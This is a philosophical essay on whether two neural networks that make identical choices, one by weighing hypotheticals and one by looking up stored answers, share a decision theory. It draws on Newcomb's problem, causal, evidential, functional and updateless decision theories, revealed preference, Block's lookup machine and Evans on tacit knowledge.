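# Same choices, different computations: when two networks share a decision theory

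## What it means to choose alike and to compute alike

A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action, given an agent's beliefs, its goals and a decision problem. Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s about which rule is correct, mostly over a handful of puzzles in which the rival rules lead to different choices. We can also ask which rule a particular person or machine has, and this becomes difficult to answer when two systems behave identically but work differently.

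Two neural networks, A and B, use different computations to make decisions. For each action available in a decision problem, A constructs a picture of how the world would be if it took that action, which decision theorists call a hypothetical. It assigns a value to each hypothetical and returns the action with the highest value. B recognises the problem and returns the choice it has stored for it, without constructing any hypotheticals. If A and B return the same choice in every decision problem anyone could put to them, do they have the same decision theory?

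We deliberately assume that the two networks give the same answer to every question, because networks that agreed on a hundred test questions might still differ on the next one. Under this assumption, any difference that matters must lie in how they arrive at their answers.

Researchers commonly judge which decision theory an AI system follows by its answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark, DTBench, with 537 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Most test whether a model can reason correctly about the subject, but 130 probe which theory's advice the model favours. A and B would get the same score on questions of this second kind.

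### Function and algorithm

In computer science terms, the two networks compute the same function but use different algorithms. A function pairs each input with one output, regardless of the steps that produce it. An algorithm is a series of steps that computes a function, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

Sorting is the standard example. The function takes a list and returns the same items in order, so 4, 2, 3, 1 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Bubble sort compares each item with the next and swaps them if they are out of order, repeating from the front until a pass needs no swaps. The first pass turns 4, 2, 3, 1 into 2, 3, 1, 4. The second gives 2, 1, 3, 4, the third gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and the fourth needs no swaps. Merge sort instead splits the list into single items and joins them in order. 4 and 2 become 2, 4, while 3 and 1 become 1, 3. It then merges these two lists by repeatedly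 taking the smaller of their front items.

Merge sort needs five comparisons here and this simple version of bubble sort needs twelve. The finished list doesn't show which program ran, but the contents of memory partway through do. After one pass, bubble sort has 2, 3, 1, 4 in memory, while merge sort has 2, 4, 1, 3 after its first round of merging. Network B is something like a third program that sorts without comparing any items, by using a table that pairs every list it will ever be given with the sorted version.

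Sameness of algorithm is a stricter test than sameness of function, but it is also less clear. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) places algorithms between programs and functions. It defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially the same", and several such classes can compute one function. But it acknowledges that judging when two programs are essentially the same is partly subjective.

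*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) describes problems with two tests for whether programs are the same algorithm. If matching inputs and outputs are enough, then a fast method for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network is the same algorithm as a brute-force search. Requiring identical code means that adding a comment to a program makes a new algorithm. Doubrovinski instead defines a distance between programs that compute the same function. A chain of rewriting rules turns one program into the other, and each rule must preserve the function of any program it is applied to. The distance is the complexity of the most complex rule in the simplest such chain. Doubrovinski proved that, for any given function, there is no upper limit on the distance between two programs that compute it.

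Comparing algorithms requires choosing a level of description, which is how much detail of the computation to count. Two systems are input-output equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a stated set. They are algorithmically identical if they carry out the same steps at a stated level of description. Networks A and B are input-output equivalent over all decision problems, but they are not algorithmically identical at any level detailed enough to show whether a system constructs hypotheticals.

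### Two problems and three theories

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, divides decision theorists more than any other puzzle. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor whose past predictions were 99% accurate put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box, and she has since left.

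*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) observes that there is still no consensus on what to do in Newcomb's problem after fifty-seven years. Neal favors taking both boxes in any version that someone could stage with present-day means, but makes an exception for a predictor who fully simulates the agent's thoughts. Such an agent cannot rule out being the simulation, and the simulation's choice does affect what goes into the box.

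The other problem is the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. They reason in the same way, from the same considerations, and both know it. The payoffs are these:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent gets nothing, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent gets $1,001,000, twin gets nothing | $1,000 each |

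The amounts match those of Newcomb's problem, which Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* is the same puzzle as the prisoners' dilemma. In both, the agent can take a sure thousand and may also get a million, depending on something her choice doesn't affect. That something is a prediction in Newcomb's problem and the other prisoner's choice in the dilemma. Simulation connects the two, because a good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same predicament and watch. The other prisoner is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one.

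Lewis accepted many kinds of replica, including an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or a pattern of beads on an abacus. The replica does not have to be reliable. With these payoffs, the puzzle arises once the agent puts the chance of a match above 50.05%, because people who leave the thousand can then expect to end up richer than people who take it. Lewis needed only a process that predicts the choice well enough, so the replica does not have to reach its choice by the same steps as the original.

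Three decision theories matter for what follows.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects. Its followers reason that the boxes are already filled and the twin is in another room, so nothing they do now can change the boxes' contents or the twin's choice. Two-boxing or defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the predictor or the twin has done, so they two-box and defect.

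Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. One-boxing is good evidence that box B is full, so it is worth $990,000 on average, while two-boxing is worth $11,000 (a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000). Cooperating is likewise good evidence that the twin cooperates, so followers of EDT one-box and cooperate.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of her decision function that would give the best outcome. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who thinks of her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Her twin computes the same function, and the predictor has an accurate model of it. When she imagines the function returning "defect", she imagines the twin defecting too, so she cooperates. By the same reasoning, she one-boxes.

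EDT and FDT thus lead to the same choices in both problems, but they lead to different choices in others, such as a version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. An agent who can see the million in box B takes both boxes if she follows EDT, since she already knows what they contain, and takes only box B if she follows FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares locate the difference between the three theories in how an agent constructs her hypotheticals. Write V for the value of the outcome and E for its expectation given the agent's beliefs. For each action *a*, she then calculates one of the following and picks the action with the highest result:

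- EDT: E(V | Act = *a*). She updates her beliefs as if she had learned that she did *a*.
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = *a*)). She sets her act to *a*, changes whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed.
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*)). She sets the output of her decision function to *a* and changes whatever depends on that output. P stands for her beliefs, G for a map of what depends on what, and x for her observations.

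The last of these requires the agent to imagine a function returning something other than its actual output, which is logically impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account yet of how to reason with one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also note that formulas like the first two can be read as a constraint on which probabilities an agent uses, as advice on constructing hypotheticals, or as a step-by-step procedure for a person or machine to follow. The choice between these readings makes no difference for most purposes, but it matters for Networks A and B. Suppose A carries out one of the three procedures. In every problem, B returns the action that A's formula picks out, but no part of B calculates the formula.

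### Sharing a theory and depending on each other

Whether A and B have the same decision theory is a question about ascription. If A and B are the two prisoners, a second question is whether B's choice depends on A's in the sense that FDT needs. If it does, then when A imagines its own decision function giving a different output, it should imagine B choosing differently too. People often treat these questions as one because the twins in the usual story are exact copies, so the answer to both is yes.

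FDT needs a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. It holds between a function and every system that would behave differently if the function's output were different. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other and their designs may differ, but if both work, both show 7336. People disagree about whether "the same function" here means only the pairing of inputs with outputs or something closer to an algorithm. DragonGod (2017) raised this question with the sorting example in *I Want to Review FDT; Are my Criticisms Legitimate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

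One system's output can depend on another's even if the two don't share a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down whatever it shows. Her writing depends on the calculator's output even if she can't add. Similarly, the predictor in Newcomb's problem needs a good model of the agent to fill the boxes correctly, but she can make her own decisions using CDT or by tossing coins.

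A shared theory does not guarantee dependence either. Two followers of CDT who want different things will often choose differently, and neither has to take the other into account. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a post by a critic of the standard version of FDT, argues that two agents can both defect even though they are trying to follow the same theory. Real agents have limited computing power, so they can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will probably do so in different ways, for instance with different shortcuts for problems too large to solve exactly. Their approximations are then different functions, and when one agent imagines a different output from its own, the standard version gives it no reason to imagine any change in the other's.

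In experiments, language models often changed their choices in response to a bare report of similarity, which could mean either choosing alike or computing alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and one defected at every score. In later trials, two of the models responded even to scores that were random noise. Kundu and colleagues note that AI agents might share the module that makes their decisions, or might know only that they gave the same responses 95% of the time in extensive tests. A follower of EDT can use the 95% directly in her calculation if she thinks it applies to the current choice. A follower of FDT still has to ask where the agreement comes from, because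 Yudkowsky and Soares do not count mere correlation as dependence. For example, if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

Whether A and B have the same decision theory is therefore a separate question from what FDT advises A to do about B. One answer is that they do, because a decision theory is a pairing of problems with actions, and A and B make identical choices. A second is that they don't, because the procedure matters and B never constructs a hypothetical. A third is that no fact settles the question, because no fact settles which algorithm a system runs. There is a related position in computer science, where *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no suitable equivalence relation sorts programs into algorithms.

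## The view that identical choices make an identical decision theory

On the first of the three answers, a decision theory is just a map from decision problems to choices, so Networks A and B share one. How each network arrives at its choices matters to anyone building or repairing it, but doesn't affect which theory it follows.

Each problem that goes into the map must include the agent's beliefs and goals. Otherwise two followers of CDT who wanted different things would count as following different theories. An observer who sees only choices may struggle to separate an agent's goals from its rule, but that only makes it harder to find out what the map is.

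One argument for this view is that philosophers mostly use decision theories to judge choices. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for judging acts, from a decision procedure, which someone follows in order to act. The standard for winning at chess is checkmate, but a player who wants to win follows other rules, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, someone could meet the utilitarian standard in every decision without ever having heard of utilitarianism. If decision theories are standards of this kind, Network B meets whichever one Network A meets, because they make the same choices. It is less clear whether functional decision theory is such a standard, since MacAskill could not tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to assess acts, agents, decision procedures or the outputs of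 procedures.

### Revealed preference

Economists have long worked with a similar idea. In the revealed-preference tradition, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in the 1930s, they infer what people prefer from what they choose. *The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2008) is an uncompromising defence of this approach, written in response to neuroeconomics, which brings evidence from psychology and neuroscience into economics.

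Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in the chapter. The first is that only evidence about choices should count in testing an economic theory. The second is that a theory's content consists solely of what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are equivalent. The third is that a theory should represent choices, ideally by describing the agent as maximising something.

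Only the second claim matters for A and B. Gul and Pesendorfer write that "the testable implications of a theory are its content", and they call a change to a theory "vacuous" if it leads to no new predictions about behaviour. By that standard, the claim that A follows FDT while B only imitates it is vacuous.

This view is more sensible than it may sound. An economist who wants to predict how much a tax will reduce smoking needs to know how smokers respond to prices, but doesn't need to know what they are thinking when they buy cigarettes. Tying a theory's content to choices also prevents endless arguments about differences that no choice could reveal.

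### What a representation theorem proves

Representation theorems provide the mathematical support for revealed preference. They show that if a set of choices meets certain conditions, there is a utility function (a numerical score for each option) that the choices maximise.

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. Four apples and two pears would have cost only $8, so she seems to prefer the bundle she bought. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on four apples and two pears, although her first bundle would now have cost only $8. This time she seems to prefer the second bundle to the first, so her two purchases form a cycle.

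*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results that grew out of Afriat's 1967 theorem. The theorem states that a set of purchases fits a consumer who maximises some continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it is free of cycles like this one. It establishes only that the purchases fit such a consumer, so a shopper who buys whatever is on her mother's list also passes the test, as long as the lists contain no cycles.

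For choices under uncertainty, the theorems supply probabilities as well as utilities. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, describes Eve, who has utility 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song, and who thinks there is a 25% chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. A gamble that gives her Beyoncé on a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise is worth 95 to her, and the reverse gamble is worth 85. She therefore ranks Aerosmith first, then the first gamble, then the second, then Beyoncé. But she would rank the options the same way with any probability below 50%, and with any utilities that put Aerosmith above Beyoncé.

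A richer set of choices would narrow this down, though never completely. Dietrich and List point out that choices under risk do not fix the zero or the unit of a utility function, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

An agent's choices also don't determine how it combines its beliefs with its utilities. Suppose an agent maximises the sum of *p* × *u*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome and *u* its utility. Another agent could store its confidence as *b* = 9*p* + 1, which runs from 1 to 10, and maximise the sum of (*b* − 1) × *u*. It would make the same choices, because its sum is always nine times the first. Anyone who thinks a decision theory is a map will call these two notations for one theory, which seems right in this case. Saying the same of A and B is a much bigger step, since B has no formula at all.

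FDT also has a representation theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from the philosopher James Joyce. Because A and B make the same choices, anything such a theorem proves about A from its choices is also true of B.

Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, turns this into an objection. For any person choosing from a finite set of options, there is a program that reads the menu and prints what that person would choose, so no evidence about choices can distinguish the two. Gul and Pesendorfer define what is better for an individual as what she would choose, so they would have to say that the program has a welfare of its own. Schipper thinks most economists would find that absurd. The objection has less force against the view about decision theories, because someone can believe that B follows FDT without believing that anything is good or bad for B.

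Schipper's other result is more awkward for the view. No procedure can determine for every program whether it makes a given set of choices, even by reading the program's code. For any program and input, we can build a second program that runs the first one on that input and, if it finishes, answers from a table of those choices. The second program makes the choices in the table if and only if the first one finishes. A general test for choices would therefore also test whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no such test exists.

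So sameness of choice sometimes can't be checked, though being checkable was supposed to be its great advantage. This should not be much of a worry for A and B if they are ordinary networks that run for a fixed number of steps, because such networks always finish. The only obstacle is the number of problems to try.

### Choosing a whole mapping at once

The mathematics of updateless decision theory comes close to the view. Wei Dai proposed the theory on LessWrong, and McAllister (2011) formally states two versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. In the first, UDT1, an agent receives an input, calculates the expected utility of each output it could give to that input, and returns the best one.

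The second version, UDT1.1, does its main calculation without reference to the input. It compares complete mappings, each of which assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. Write *f* for a mapping, E for a possible history of the world, U(E) for the utility of that history, and M(*f*, E) for the probability that E happens if the agent implements *f*. The agent scores each mapping by adding up the possible histories:

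EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

It picks the mapping with the highest score, *f\**, and when an input X arrives, it returns *f\**(X).

Dai made this change because UDT1 can fail when copies of an agent need to act differently. Suppose two copies sit in separate rooms. One sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2. Each must say "A" or "B", and each wins $10 if their answers differ. There are four mappings:

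| Answer to 1 | Answer to 2 | Each copy wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | nothing |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | nothing |

A UDT1 agent who sees the number 1 compares only her own two answers. Neither is better unless she has some idea of what her copy will say on seeing a 2. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four rows. Two of them tie, but both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so they pick the same row and win.

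M takes only the mapping and the history as arguments, so two agents that implement *f* in different ways get the same score. McAllister also notes that an agent that remembers *f\** doesn't need to calculate expected utility again. So after its first calculation, a UDT1.1 agent can work much like Network B.

This helps the view, but UDT1.1 is a rule for selecting a mapping, not one of the mappings the view compares. Agents with different goals or beliefs will use it to select different mappings. The natural response is to count U and M as part of the problem. UDT1.1 is then a map from goals and beliefs to mappings, and a large enough table could store it.

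### Fair problems

UDT1.1 can leave out an agent's implementation only if outcomes don't depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a similar restriction to fair decision problems, where the payoffs depend only on what the agent does or what others predict it will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate an unfair problem with "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of picking the action that comes first alphabetically. It does badly in most problems, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards the agents who follow it and punishes everyone else. A defender of two-boxing can say that Newcomb's problem is rigged in the same way, in favour of EDT and FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds to the decision she expects and not to how the agent reaches it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

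In every fair problem, A and B earn the same amount. Holders of this view argue that if earnings depend only on outputs, no other difference between the two networks is worth naming.

This argument has two problems. First, a predictor could pay a million dollars to any system that constructs hypotheticals, so she would pay A and not B. Yudkowsky and Soares would call her game unfair, but they need the distinction between a procedure and its outputs to explain why. Second, setting such games aside may be a good way to compare the advice of different theories, but it does not show that a procedure is nothing more than its outputs.

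The other problem is that in ordinary environments, outcomes often depend on which procedure is used. Anyone who pays for computing by the second will notice whether she is running bubble sort or merge sort. Someone who holds the view can count running time as part of the output, but then A and B may no longer be equivalent.

### When evidential theories choose as CDT does

The view also has to account for theories that recommend the same acts but that philosophers count as different. For example, some versions of EDT agree with CDT in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem.

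In the smoking lesion problem, smoking correlates with a fatal lung cancer, but only because an arterial lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99% of people with the lesion get the cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. CDT recommends smoking because smoking does not cause the cancer.

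Standard EDT recommends refraining, because choosing to smoke would be evidence that the agent has the lesion. Suppose she thinks that 80% of people who choose to smoke have the lesion, compared with 20% of those who refrain. Refraining is then worth $794,000 to her and smoking only $207,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention two ways to get a version of EDT that smokes and two-boxes: the tickle defence, which they credit to Ellery Eells, and ratification, which they credit to Richard Jeffrey.

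The tickle defence assumes that the lesion can influence a deliberate choice only through what the agent wants and believes, for instance by giving her a craving (the "tickle"). An agent who knows her own mind notices the craving before she chooses. The craving is evidence that she has the lesion, but once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence. If the craving makes her 90% sure that she has the lesion, she stays 90% sure whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so she smokes. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. Whatever the predictor relied on affects the agent's choice through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows those, she learns nothing new about box B from her choice, so she takes both boxes.

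Ratification instead separates deciding from doing. The agent supposes that she has decided on an option and asks whether carrying it out would then be best. If so, the option is ratifiable, and she should choose a ratifiable option. On this account, Newcomb's predictor has predicted her decision, so if she decided on one box and her hand slipped at the last moment, the contents of box B would not change.

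| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Has decided on one box** | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| **Has decided on both boxes** | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In each row, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion influences the decision, and smoking adds $1,000 whichever decision the agent supposes she has made, so only smoking is ratifiable.

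The view counts two theories as one only if they agree on every decision problem, so agreement on these two problems is not enough to make the amended theories the same as CDT. Suppose Newcomb's predictor can foresee slips of the hand as well as decisions, and is 99% accurate about what the agent will actually do. Then, whatever the agent has decided, taking one box is worth far more than taking both. One-boxing becomes the only ratifiable option, while CDT still recommends two-boxing. The tickle defence fails if the agent is poor at noticing her own cravings, because her smoking is then evidence again about whether she has the lesion. CDT still recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that EDT fails for similar reasons in some problems where neither device helps.

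A proponent of the tickle defence could exclude such cases by restricting decision theory to agents who know their own minds. If amended EDT and CDT agree on every remaining problem, the view implies that they are one theory.

I think people who hold this view can accept that. Physicists can derive the same orbits from Newton's forces or from a principle of least action, and they commonly treat these as two formulations of one mechanics. Likewise, the two camps could be giving different reasons for one theory. That would still be a strange description of the debate, since one camp thinks causation is what matters in choosing and the other thinks an agent can do without it. A more serious difficulty is that whether two theories count as the same depends on which agents they cover. EDT with the tickle defence and CDT would be the same theory if they covered only people who are aware of their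 own beliefs and desires, but different theories if they also covered even one smoker who doesn't notice the urge to smoke.

### The mentalist reply

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of an agent and not just a way of describing its behaviour. They accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists use broken pots as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, few people doubt that electrons exist, even though physicists see only the traces electrons leave in a cloud chamber.

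An economist could therefore accept that choices are the only evidence for her theories and still believe that the theories describe something other than choices. To support the view about A and B, she would need the stronger claim that there is nothing besides choices for a theory to describe.

They illustrate the point with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes large apples politely takes the medium one when she can choose between large, medium and small. When only the medium and small apples are left, she takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. Her choices could come from a norm against taking the biggest apple or from complicated preferences about apples in particular settings.

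Dietrich and List argue that one of the two explanations can still be the correct one. The explanations imply different mechanisms inside the guest and different reasons she would honestly give if asked, and they may lead to different predictions about new situations. New situations cannot distinguish network A from network B, but someone could look inside them and find hypotheticals only in A.

Dietrich and List mainly argue that people should provisionally accept whatever their best scientific theories are committed to, and that the best theories of economic choice are committed to preferences and beliefs. A mentalist needs more than this here, because the disagreement about A and B is over the rule that turns preferences and beliefs into action. Dietrich and List leave it to research to establish what kind of rule people follow. They deny, for instance, that a good theory has to describe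 people as maximising anything.

The decision theorist Peter Wakker draws a distinction that is more useful for A and B. A paramorphic model describes an agent's choices correctly but not the processes behind them, while a homeomorphic model describes both correctly. The formula that A calculates is a homeomorphic model of A and a paramorphic model of B.

### The behaviourist's answer

A behaviourist can reply that it is hard to say what makes a model of the processes correct. Functionalism is the position that something counts as a preference or a belief because of its causal role. Clarke argues that functionalist hypotheses risk becoming no more than claims about inputs and outputs.

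Suppose Eve's circumstances set her utilities and probabilities, and these determine her choice. If a system makes the choices this hypothesis predicts, then in each set of circumstances it enters some physical state that leads to its choice. We can group together all the states it enters in circumstances where, according to the hypothesis, Eve's utility for Aerosmith is 100, and define the system as having utility 100 for Aerosmith whenever it is in one of those states. If we do the same for every other utility and probability, the system has "utilities" and "probabilities" that respond to its circumstances and lead to its choices, as the hypothesis requires.

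This works on Network B if it enters a different internal state for each problem it recognises. We can group the states B enters on problems where A values one-boxing at $990,000, and say that B values one-boxing at $990,000 whenever it is in one of those states. If we do the same for A's other valuations, B "has" all of them.

The obvious objection is that such a collection of states isn't a genuine variable. In Clarke's example, solid, liquid and gas are the values of a genuine variable, while many people would deny that "red solid or blue liquid" and "blue solid or red liquid" are. But Clarke thinks any restriction strong enough to rule out the artificial variables would commit economists to risky claims about what happens in the brain.

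That is a real drawback for economists, who can rarely observe a shopper's thinking, but a smaller one for researchers who can inspect both networks. Clarke's argument also applies only to two-step hypotheses. If A's valuations affect something besides its choice, such as what it reports about the option it rejected, B's artificial valuations would have to reproduce that effect too.

A behaviourist can say that reports like these are not choices, so a theory of choice can ignore them. Clarke sees the dispute in economics as largely about which facts about an agent economists ultimately want to know. Someone who only wants to know what A and B will choose loses nothing by saying they have the same decision theory.

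## The view that the procedure makes the decision theory

Saying that A and B have the same decision theory leaves out information about why they choose as they do and what they would do if part of them broke. The second answer to the question about the two networks starts from this loss. It holds that a system has a decision theory only if the theory's rule helps to produce its choices. A chooses by comparing hypotheticals, while B draws its choices from its store, so on this view B doesn't have A's decision theory, though it may have another or none.

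### A machine that looks up every reply

The best-known argument that inner workings matter in this way is about intelligence. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He argues that two systems could respond alike to everything anyone might say to them, yet one be fully intelligent and the other not at all.

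Block's example is a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A large team of programmers lists every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types an opening sentence, the machine randomly picks one of the conversations that begin with it and prints that conversation's second sentence. After the person's next remark, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences so far and prints its fourth.

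The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

Nobody could build such a machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, so one conceivable machine that has this capacity but lacks intelligence is enough to refute them. The same reply can be made for B, which would need to store an entry for every decision problem.

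B resembles Block's machine in another way if its designers filled its store by running A on every problem and recording the results. Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. His excellent moves are evidence of the grandmasters' skill, not his own. Likewise, B's one-boxing would be evidence of the theory A follows.

A defender of the procedural view can avoid setting the standard too high by allowing that a network which evaluated the actions in a different order from A, or in a different internal code, would still have A's decision theory. Block allows for similar differences in the case of intelligence. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose minds work by different methods. It would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Psychologism avoids this because it holds only that at least one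 kind of processing cannot amount to intelligence. The defender still has to say which differences matter, and that depends on the level of description. Block had a similar difficulty, since he could say only that his machine lacked a certain "richness" of processing.

The argument also needs some adjustment before it applies to decision theories. A thermostat has no intelligence, but most people would say it follows a rule for switching the heating on and off. B could also have no intelligence and still follow FDT in that undemanding sense.

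Some philosophers reject Block's verdict on the machine itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, by Pelczar, defends a version of input-output functionalism, the view that a system has the same mental properties as a person if its outputs depend on its inputs in the same way as those of the person's brain. Pelczar describes a computer that replaces someone's brain. It looks up each pattern of signals from the senses in the first column of a spreadsheet, sends the muscles the signals in the second column, and then opens the sheet named in the third. Input-output functionalists say that this system has a mind. They can add that two systems can both believe that voles are mammals even if very different internal states give them that belief.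 Someone who reasons like this will say that A and B share a decision theory and differ only in what gives it to them.

Block's machine will therefore probably persuade only people who already find it obvious that a lookup table can't think. Defenders of the procedural view need to explain what a rule does in a system that has it.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars. One grammar is old-fashioned and draws on Latin, and the other is modern and streamlined, but they count exactly the same sentences as correct, so the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, in that they describe it truly. But each grammar guides only the half of the boys who learned it, because a grammar has to shape a boy's speech in order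 to guide it.

A rule can also fit behaviour without guiding it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations describe her movements, but she doesn't need to know the equations to keep her balance. If she were following them, they would help explain what she does. By this standard, A's formula fits both networks' choices but explains only A's.

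Quine would not have accepted this so quickly. As he used the word, a rule "guides" someone only if she knows it and can state it. The schoolboys can do that, but a network that calculates expected values may be unable to describe the calculation. Quine was questioning a claim he attributed to Noam Chomsky and his followers, that native speakers unconsciously follow one grammar and not another that allows the same sentences. He did not rule this out, but he wanted to know what would count as evidence for it.

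If two grammars divide a sentence into different parts and we have no test for which division is the real one, asking native speakers doesn't help, because we don't understand our own question. The same is true of asking a network whether it follows FDT. B could answer "yes" only because that answer is in its store. Quine required that talk of unconscious guidance be tied to something speakers would observably do, beyond accepting and rejecting sentences.

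Psychologists have tried to meet a condition like this. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same program, whatever the hardware. Networks A and B are only weakly equivalent. For Pylyshyn, a computer model explains how people think only if it is strongly equivalent to them. A pocket calculator gets the same sums right as a schoolchild, but we learn little about how she adds by studying the calculator.

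Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, lists three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence: relative complexity, errors and intermediate states. Here is how they might apply to A and B:

- **Relative complexity.** A has more hypotheticals to construct when there are ten actions than when there are two, so it should need more time. B retrieves one entry in either case. This evidence disappears if both networks always run for the same fixed number of steps.
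- **Errors.** Slight noise in A's valuations would cause mistakes mainly where two actions are nearly tied. Noise that scrambled entries in B's store would cause mistakes anywhere, including where one action is better by a million dollars.
- **Intermediate states.** If A evaluates actions one at a time, then partway through a problem it has a value for one action and none yet for the next. B never has either.

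*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that evidence such as processing times and verbal reports cannot help us choose between computational models of the mind unless the types of state in the models correspond to types of brain state. It concludes that psychologists have to study procedures and brains together. Researchers who can record everything that happens inside a network are better placed than psychologists, but they still have to find out which of its states, if any, are hypotheticals.

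### A language of one hundred sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans offered a more direct way to meet Quine's condition. He imagined a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means bald and *G* means happy, so *Fa* means that John is bald and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

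One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21. Ten give the references of the names, ten give the meanings of the predicates, and the last states that a sentence is true if the thing named has the property the predicate expresses. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so both fit anyone who speaks the language.

Evans held that a speaker could still have tacit knowledge of one theory and not the other. This means, roughly, that her understanding has the same structure as the theory, even if she can't state any of its axioms. The difference would show in how she learns, loses and revises the language.

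Suppose the 21 axioms describe how a speaker's understanding works, and she already knows how names and predicates combine. Ten well-chosen sentences can introduce every name and every predicate once, and she will then understand the other ninety without having met them. If an injury destroys her grasp of *a*, she stops understanding the ten sentences that contain it. If she loses *F* as well, she has lost nineteen in total, since *Fa* contains both. If she finds out that *F* means "bearded" rather than "bald", she reinterprets ten sentences at once.

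A speaker whose understanding follows the 100 axioms has to learn each sentence separately. She can stop understanding any one of them and still understand the other 99, and correcting her about *Fa* doesn't change how she understands *Fb*.

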